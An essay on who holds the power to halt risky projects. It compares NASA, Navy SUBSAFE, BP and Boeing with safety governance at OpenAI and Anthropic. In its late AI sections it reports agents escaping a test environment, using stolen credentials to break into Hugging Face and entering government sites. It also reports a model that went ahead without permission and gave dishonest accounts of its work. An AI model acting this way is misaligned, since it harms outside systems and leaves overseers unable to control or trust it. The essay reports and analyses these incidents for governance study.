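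Attention from stock analysts may also make workplaces safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially in industries with weak unions. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in their chief executives' contracts. The two findings are compatible, since outside scrutiny could improve safety in general even if a profit target that is only just within reach makes it worse for a while.

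### Judging a decision before anyone knows the result

People can recognise a bad decision process without waiting for a disaster. The table compares four decisions using only what people knew or did before each flight.

| Decision | Did the officials in charge of the launch hear the objection? | What new work supported going ahead? | What if the objectors were right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's O-rings | No | None | Managers relied on a backup ring that NASA had officially ruled out |
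| Ice on Challenger's launch pad | Yes, in ambiguous terms | Calculations of where the ice would fall | No plan, only another inspection of the pad |
| Foam on Discovery | Yes | Computer models and wind-tunnel tests | The crew could wait on the space station for a rescue |
| Artemis II's heat shield | Yes, but Camarda says he could not present his case | Ground tests and a new re-entry path | Engineers had studied the loss of large pieces |

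The O-ring decision is the worst in the table, and it would have been just as bad if Challenger had landed safely. But such a table is easy to draw up once the outcomes are known, and Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment suggests that warning people about hindsight does not help much. It would be better for outsiders to review overrides without being told what happened next. An organisation could record each override and the reasons for it at the time, then give reviewers a random sample that includes overrides that ended well. With ten overrides a year, each carrying a 1% chance of disaster, the organisation would wait ten years on average for a disaster to expose a problem that reviewers might find in the first year's records.

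## Whether giving others the power to stop work prevents bad overrides

Outside reviewers can find bad decisions in an organisation's records, but only after the launches or dives have happened. Investigators of many disasters have also recommended giving someone outside the project the power to stop a launch or dive beforehand, and organisations have tried this in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who can reverse it |
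|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy submarine certification | Technical and safety offices separate from the project | Every submarine needs their agreement before it goes to sea | The process stays stopped until someone resolves the problem |
| NASA's technical authorities | Engineering, safety and medical officials outside the project | A review before each flight, or a formal dissent | NASA's administrator |
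| Shipping's designated person ashore | A safety contact with access to top management, but no veto | A concern from a ship | Senior management |
| BP's safety and operational risk unit | Specialists who do not report to project managers | Their own checks | The chief executive |
| Boeing's safety committee and chief safety officer | Directors and a senior executive | Reports that reach them | The full board or the chief executive |
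| Stop-work authority | Any employee | The employee's own judgment | Usually a supervisor |

### What the US Navy demands before a submarine dives

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. The Navy also thinks that spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine back to the surface.

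Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this type. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those joints were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. It went to sea with most of its joints untested by the new method.

Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that bring it back up after flooding. The people working on each part must keep "objective quality evidence", such as signed weld records and test results. The Navy will not certify a submarine without this evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to dive, and missing evidence stops the process even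 if nobody objects.

The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents this evidence to a certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority and of a separate safety office must attend and agree. Any of them can halt the certification until someone resolves the issue. The Navy holds a second review after sea trials, before it allows unrestricted operations. Only the technical authority can approve a departure from the rules, so programme managers cannot waive a requirement themselves, the way Mulloy did six times for the shuttle's boosters.

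### How much of the Navy's record is due to SUBSAFE

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. But that rate includes the much cruder submarines of the 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, including Thresher, which is one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1%. So the improvement is probably real, but it is harder to say how much of it came from the power to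 stop certification, because the Navy also improved its designs, materials and training, partly through SUBSAFE itself.

SUBSAFE also deteriorated. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the next year it set up an independent office to audit the work. Reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. Standards for the shuttle's O-rings were slipping in a similar way in the same years, but the Navy's auditors caught the problem before another submarine sank.

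The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied SUBSAFE as a model for NASA and thought it relatively immune to budget pressure. But two months later, Sullivan told Congress he worried that staff cuts the Navy had been told to make might leave too few engineers to oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

The Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks US Air Force rockets and writes a formal letter when it considers one ready to launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the independent checks with reducing engineering errors. But the two sets of launches may have used different rockets, and new designs fail more often than mature ones, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

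### NASA's two attempts at independence

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's projects. NASA created one at headquarters in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA still had not changed it by the time it lost Columbia.

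In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA's managers and the shuttle contractor holding the others. No such office existed when engineers were asking for pictures of Columbia's wing. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board they "simply listened and concurred". Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the Challenger teleconference.

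The Board recommended a technical authority paid directly by headquarters. According to the recommendation's text in Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. This would have taken the decision about the October 2002 foam loss away from the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte told the journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

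NASA first gave this authority to individual experts who were funded by headquarters and did not report to programme managers. In 2006 Griffin moved it into the engineering departments of NASA's centres, with a separate reporting line to the administrator. This made better use of the people who knew the hardware, but some of them also worked on the projects they were judging. The "no-go" votes on Discovery that year showed that objections could now reach the administrator, who could still overrule them.

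### Bringing Starliner home without its crew

A flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this system in 2024. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other had problems. On 5 June 2024 Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a stay of about eight days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

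NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters and arguing about whether the astronauts could go home in the Starliner capsule. NASA decided at a flight readiness review on 24 August, where staff can present formal dissents, as NASA (2024) had explained that week. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) lists the officials who voted, including the engineering, safety and medical technical authorities and managers of the programmes involved. All of them wanted Starliner to return empty. Boeing voted to bring the crew home in it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SpaceX to return Boeing's Starliner astronauts from space next year* (2024), but could not outvote NASA.

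NASA (2024) cited uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence" in its announcement. It treated disagreement and inconclusive data as reasons not to fly, whereas on the Challenger teleconference they had counted against the engineers who wanted to wait.

NASA also had an easier choice than it did in 1986. The astronauts were safe on the station and a SpaceX capsule could bring them home, though not until the following year. Even so, two of the managers involved told SpaceNews that the decision was very close.

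Starliner landed safely that September. Officials said afterwards, according to The Space Review, that its problems on the way down would not have endangered a crew. But the later investigation found that a thruster on the crew capsule had failed during the return, leaving only one other that could control movement in the same direction. If that one had also failed, anyone on board would have died.

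### Why NASA launched Starliner with a crew

The investigation team's report, published in February 2026, gives a much worse picture of how NASA had been making decisions (NASA, 2026). The team interviewed 66 people. Some felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. The August vote was unanimous, but it followed months in which people had found it hard to disagree.

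The more serious failure came before the crewed launch. According to The Space Review, tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, showed that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk and launched Wilmore and Williams without resolving the problem. NASA's technical authorities, which had existed for almost two decades, did not stop the launch.

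The team traced this partly to NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the contract, which left the agency without enough data or knowledge about the capsule. NASA's reviewers had the power to refuse, but they knew too little about the thrusters to use it well. The team also blamed poor engineering at Boeing and NASA's determination to have two working spacecraft, which had led the agency to accept more risk.

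NASA's new administrator, Isaacman, was harsher still, saying that people in the programme had gone beyond reasonable advocacy and put the crew at risk. He may not be impartial, since he was criticising his predecessors and had flown twice in SpaceX's rival capsule. But the team finished its report before he took office, so its findings do not depend on his view.

NASA had also not declared the flight a mishap in 2024, although the cost was about a hundred times the $2 million threshold. Isaacman attributed this to concern about the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA's safety panel thought that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. The Columbia Board had wanted to take decisions about how to classify failures away from the programmes, so that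 a programme could not protect itself by understating a failure.

### Access to the top without a veto

Shipping relies on a weaker arrangement. Companies must have a safety contact, called a "designated person ashore", who monitors safety and makes sure that ships get enough support from land, but cannot forbid a voyage. The rules requiring this followed a 1987 disaster in which the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people.

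The cargo ship El Faro sailed into a hurricane near the Bahamas in October 2015. Its captain reached the company's designated person by telephone roughly half an hour before the ship sank, when nobody on land could have saved it. All 33 people aboard died. Designated persons may solve many problems earlier, but the loss of El Faro shows that this safeguard is limited because it depends on someone calling them.

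BP went further in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, by creating a safety and operational risk organisation with its own specialists inside the company's businesses. They had the power to intervene in BP's technical work and reported to the organisation's head, who reported to the chief executive. At Macondo, by contrast, Guide had been responsible for both the rig's safety and its operations.

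The absence of another Macondo is weak evidence that the reform worked. If BP would have averaged one such disaster every 30 years without the reform, it would still have had a 60% chance of going 15 years without one. A 2022 fire that killed two workers at a refinery BP ran near Toledo, Ohio, doesn't prove that the reform failed, either. Better evidence would be how often the specialists stopped work and how often somebody overruled them.

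### Boeing's missing bolts

After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee. The company also had engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair rivets. Someone then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, but nobody made one, so no inspector knew to check it. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

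Nobody overruled an engineer about the bolts. Boeing's reforms had made it easier to raise concerns with top management, but nobody had a concern about the bolts to raise. SUBSAFE is better suited to this kind of error because a missing record is itself a reason to refuse certification. Its auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records, but they could still miss a part that somebody removed without starting the paperwork.

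In February 2024, a panel of experts reviewing Boeing for the FAA reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The panel had started work long before the door plug accident, so the accident was less likely to have influenced its findings. Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. An employee who is formally independent of a project's managers may therefore still have reason to fear them.

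Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, is more positive, writing in the company's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) that Boeing is "on the right path". But Boeing has promised improvements before. After Starliner's troubled first flight in 2019, NASA announced that Boeing would improve its engineering board's authority, and thrusters failed again on each of the next two flights.

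### Why employees rarely stop work

Stop-work authority may not work in practice, even though it looks like the strongest safeguard because everybody is given it. Before the Columbia investigation was complete, NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that this did not reflect reality.

To use this authority, a worker must recognise the danger, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew failed to do during the pressure test. The worker must also believe it is their place to object. After Columbia, reporters asked engineers at NASA's Langley center why they had not raised their worries with the shuttle's managers, and the engineers replied that people "need to stick to their expertise". The organisational researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that employees often take such rules for granted. Many believe,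 for example, that they need solid data before they speak up or must not go over their boss's head.

Workers also have a personal incentive not to stop work. Suppose a rig worker thinks there is a 1% chance that a strange reading means a blowout. Stopping for an hour costs $40,000, while a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company should want the worker to stop. But 99 times out of 100 there would have been no blowout, and a supervisor who judges decisions by their results will remember the worker as someone who wasted $40,000.

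Companies can reduce this problem by making stops routine. In Toyota's factories, workers pull a cord when they notice a fault. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the fault in time. Because pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, workers can do it without accusing anyone of recklessness. Making stops routine is easier in a car factory, where small faults appear every day and people can quickly see whether the worker was right. A drilling crew may never see a blowout, so it gets far less practice at deciding when to stop.

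### The cost of adding more vetoes

Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned launches are dangerous. A careful reviewer stops half of the dangerous launches but delays 5% of the safe ones. The table shows what happens if a launch needs the agreement of three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent. In the last row, each reviewer relies on the others to find problems and so stops only 20% of dangerous launches and 2% of safe ones.

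| Reviewers | Dangerous launches stopped (out of 10) | Safe launches delayed (out of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 5.0 | 50 |
| Three careful reviewers | 8.8 | 141 |
| Three who rely on one another | 4.9 | 58 |

Three careful reviewers prevent almost four more disasters than one does, but they also cause about 90 more needless delays. The extra reviewers are well worth having if a delay costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, as in the earlier example, but not if a failure would cost only $10 million. Three reviewers who rely on one another cause more delays than one careful reviewer and prevent no more disasters.

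Giving several people the power to stop work can make each of them feel less responsible. NASA's flight readiness reviews required signatures from everyone responsible, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this in effect left nobody accountable. Managers may also take more risks if they believe a safety office will catch any mistake. SUBSAFE reduces this problem by giving the programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office different jobs, so none can assume that another has already done its work.

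### What keeps a veto working

SUBSAFE has the best evidence, though this is only a comparison of losses before and after the program began. Starliner is evidence that NASA's technical authorities can take part in a good decision but can also fail to stop a bad one. The evidence for the other arrangements is much weaker. Investigators recommend them because they would address something that went wrong, which is a reason to try them but does not show that they work.

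The cases suggest that some vetoes fail because the reviewer depends on the project for money or promotion, and so has a reason to approve it. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also held up as a model, gives its director a term of at least eight years, long enough to outlast many deadlines and the managers who set them. The programme's leaders also expect managers to look for weaknesses themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. Ham's team could have done this when nobody asked a technical question about the foam.

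Reviewers also need enough staff and information to form their own view. NASA's safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its latest annual report, according to NASA. In the same report, the panel warned that budget cuts would reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The agency could lose the people who know when to refuse to sign, even if its sign-off rules stayed the same.

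In 2026 NASA changed its reporting lines again. Its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, is now also its chief engineer, which NASA says will protect the autonomy of engineering decisions. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* reports that NASA's mission directorates now answer directly to Isaacman, while its centre directors still answer to Kshatriya. This keeps the chief engineer out of the missions' chain of command and gives the post more status, but its holder now has many other responsibilities. If Kshatriya objects to a flight that a mission directorate wants, both sides can take the dispute to Isaacman, who can still overrule his chief engineer.

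## What the cases imply for AI chief executives with final authority over safety

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, the chief executive shares final authority over safety with another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the two "make the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to train or release a model. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, a group of senior safety staff makes recommendations that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject", under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Chief executive Sam Altman heads that leadership, and a board committee oversees its decisions. Both companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

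### Who has to prove what before a release

The Challenger engineers lost their argument because they could not prove that the seals would fail. OpenAI reversed that burden of proof in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra and slowed work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

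OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded the software that monitors its models during training and testing. If the software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule would have required the Deepwater Horizon's crew to stop when nobody could explain the 1,400 psi reading. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

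OpenAI both wants to release the model and decides when the evidence is good enough to end a pause. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 15 September, and describes concerns that its behaviour was harder to monitor. OpenAI's new safeguards may well have been adequate, but the company did not need anyone outside it to agree before releasing the model.

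OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had hoped to release in October. It did not require proof that the model would cause a disaster. Researchers had found that the model was worse than its predecessor, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

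This is good evidence that an AI developer can heed its researchers at a real commercial cost. It does not show how often OpenAI overrides them, because overruled objections, unlike cancelled releases, usually don't make the news. OpenAI also made the announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it had more reason than usual to look careful.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would have put the burden of proof on those who object. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Thiokol's engineers could not have met that standard. A 5% chance of killing thousands of people would be intolerable, but a court might not call it imminent, and the company would hold most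 of the evidence. The standard does have a purpose, since blocking a harmless model is costly and a court can stop officials from blocking one for political reasons.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could gather the kind of data Boisjoly lacked. How far the plan would shift the burden of proof depends on how much evidence of risk the government would need to act.

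In its own policy, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard than the bill's. It proposes that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that third parties judge whether the argument is good enough. But it presents this as advice for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit" to following it alone.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

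AI developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since loosened several requirements and has published its reasons each time.

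| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate itself would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not call for them |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders | The dangers it addressed did not depend on them |
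| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals did | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automating AI research would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was greatly speeding it up | The threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration |

The timing of Anthropic's policy changes resembles how NASA came to accept O-ring damage that the original design had not allowed. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard shortly before first applying it to a released model. On 10 February 2026, it reported that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

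One innocent explanation is that Anthropic wrote its early thresholds for systems that did not yet exist, so some were bound to be badly placed. It also tightened some rules, such as by adding thresholds and giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to approve outside reviewers. And it publicly admitted that its assessments had become too subjective. By contrast, the page that reached NASA headquarters about the cold January 1985 flight did not mention temperature.

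When a company loosens a safety threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or rationalising, because each reason is plausible on its own, as most of the decisions at Macondo were. Companies could make the difference easier to see by applying the looser threshold only to later models, so that a model already close to the old threshold still has to meet it.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this "strikes me as a mistake". In the same update, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (TechCrunch, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). But when Astra approached the Critical threshold in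 2026, OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged and declared that the model had crossed it.

### Whether testers have enough time

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). He blamed the company's culture more than its rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

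The schedule he described was tight, since OpenAI wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. But the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra found serious faults and stopped the release, so testing can still be useful on a short schedule.

When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. It then allowed six months between rounds instead of three, arguing that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, but relaxing a deadline after missing it looks bad, and models can change a great deal in six months.

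A shortage of resources can have the same effect as a shortage of time, as Thiokol's engineers found when broken machines delayed their measurements. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The team got only about 1% to 2%, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew. None of this evidence measures how long companies spend testing each model or what they miss, so there is a weaker case that AI developers have cut testing short than that they have changed their thresholds.

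### Whether incidents count as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI restricted its research systems and brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. OpenAI treated the escape as a warning, whereas NASA in 1985 kept flying the shuttle after a seal had eroded beyond its limit.

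But OpenAI had not disclosed everything. In September, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, the company revealed that agents had entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models for a second time. Two pauses in two months could mean that OpenAI takes warnings seriously, that its first repairs were too narrow, or both.

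Robinson thinks the trouble is OpenAI's practice of releasing systems first, then looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

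Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn when failures are small, and test pilots use a version of it, as Armstrong told Mason. It becomes reckless when one step could cause a failure nobody can repair. It is hard to judge from a handful of incidents whether AI has reached that point, partly because companies that run more agents and watch them more closely will also find more misbehaviour. A nuclear plant runs for decades on a design that engineers understand well, whereas an AI developer may replace its main product several times a year. That makes nuclear procedures harder to copy, but it also makes experience with the last model a weaker reason to trust the next.

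### What happened to staff who objected

Four days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni believed all three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

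Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was involved. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, made this point when he wrote that safety researchers should not be free to reveal every technical secret, but that it was crucial what kind of information they had allegedly mishandled.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if they were justified. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened. An outside evaluator depends on staff to explain what they know, and Massey's unused complaint line shows how little an outsider may hear if employees are afraid. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff written rules about what they may tell evaluators and letting someone outside management review any dismissal connected with an investigation.

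Other departures are harder to interpret. In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protections against child exploitation. Tech Brew (2026) noted the timing, which alone does not show why she lost her job. Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026) that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week that February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. He objected to the whole enterprise, so Anthropic could not have resolved his objection by delaying a launch.

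Some people online responded to Robinson's essay by demanding that departing employees reveal how much stock they hold. The question is fair, but the answer would only partly help readers judge how free those employees are to speak, because wealth makes it easier to speak out while unsold shares give a former employee a reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic's policy has several protections that OceanGate's employees lacked. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one recipient of those reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. Internal criticism of a risk report goes to the chief executive and later to the board. A similar rule would have made it much harder to keep Thiokol's objection from NASA's top officials.

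However, these reporting channels are for breaches of the policy. At Boeing, colleagues dismissed concerns about MCAS because they found "No real requirement violation". An Anthropic employee who thinks a release is dangerous but within the rules would have to rely on internal criticism to change the decision.

### Where the comparison with rockets breaks down

Thiokol's engineers could recommend staying above 53°F because the shuttle had flown at that temperature. AI has no such tested range, because every more capable model goes beyond past experience in some way. A rule against exceeding past experience would therefore forbid all of them. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold.

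Experts also disagree about what would count as a failure. Nobody wanted O-rings to burn, but GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence contributed to both its usefulness and its danger. The dispute over persuasion was about whether OpenAI's framework should cover that category of harm at all. Anthropic also warns that future AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their safety, which an O-ring could not do.

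A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody could recall Challenger after ignition. Withdrawal helps less if the harm happens quickly or someone steals the model, and it does nothing about dangers that arise before release. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so companies need go/no-go decisions for training and testing too.

The harm from an AI system could fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose that waiting would cost a company $2 billion, that the company is worth $500 billion and that a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. A chief executive who counts only the company's losses would accept up to a 0.4% chance of disaster, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Counting everyone's losses lowers the limit to 0.02%. Even a chief executive who shares the physical danger may not be careful, as Rush was not when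 he risked his own life on Titan.

The calculation also depends on what rivals do. If they will release a similar system anyway, one company's delay removes only part of the danger. Suppose three companies are able to release such a system, and the chance of the same $10 trillion disaster is 0.1% if all three do so, 0.09% if only one waits, and zero if they all wait. One company's delay would then lower the chance by only 0.01 percentage points.

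| Who waits | Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected loss avoided | Total cost of waiting | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with no rivals | 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| One of three companies | 0.01 percentage points | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| All three companies | 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | $6 billion | Yes |

In the middle row, each chief executive can argue sincerely for going ahead, although everyone would be better off if all three waited. This is Anthropic's main reason for dropping its unconditional commitment, and a good argument for rules that bind every developer. But it is also an easy excuse, because a company can rarely be sure what its rivals will do. Going ahead gives those rivals another reason to hurry. Boeing's managers, too, were responding to a real competitor when they set the training target for the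 737 MAX.

Anthropic deals with this danger fairly well. If an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company has also promised to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, but the company itself decides whether it has a lead.

Finally, safety staff can be too strict or too lax, and a chief executive who always deferred to them would make both kinds of mistake. Anthropic later judged its original rule about self-replication too strict. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it later decided that it needed to monitor much more.

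### The case for letting the chief executive decide

Someone has to weigh a possible danger against the benefits of a release, and there are three main reasons to give that job to the chief executive.

| Argument | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One person is clearly accountable | Many people at Macondo made decisions and nobody had the job of adding up the risk | Everyone knew that Rush was in charge of Titan |
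| One person can see all the trade-offs | The officials who could have stopped Challenger never heard the engineers' objection | Blankenship received frequent reports on both production and violations |
| One person can stop work quickly | A chief executive does not need a committee's agreement to pause training | Rush kept diving after the bang |

Griffin's decision to fly Discovery is the best example of final authority working as its defenders hope. He heard both "no-go" votes, explained why he disagreed and publicly accepted responsibility. People could criticise his reasoning because they knew whose it was. In most of the six disasters, the chief executive did not make the fatal decision, so taking away the chief executive's authority would have done little to prevent them.

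OpenAI's two pauses and its cancelled release suggest that a company can also stop quickly when its leaders want to. OpenAI did not say in its announcements whether Altman made those decisions personally, so these cases are only weak evidence for giving one person final authority.

### The case against

A chief executive may see all the trade-offs and still weigh them badly. Chief executives face pressure from investors, customers and rivals more directly than anyone else in the company. They also have power over the careers of people who might object, and over much of what the board hears. Rush had both powers at OceanGate.

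A board can in theory dismiss a chief executive who takes too many risks. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). The board's reasons were not only about safety, and some of the employees who wanted him back may have thought the board was wrong. Even so, the episode shows how hard it can be to dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors support. The *New Yorker* investigation reported that Altman's allies have since filled the board. Dismissal is also too slow and drastic a response to a disagreement about a single release.

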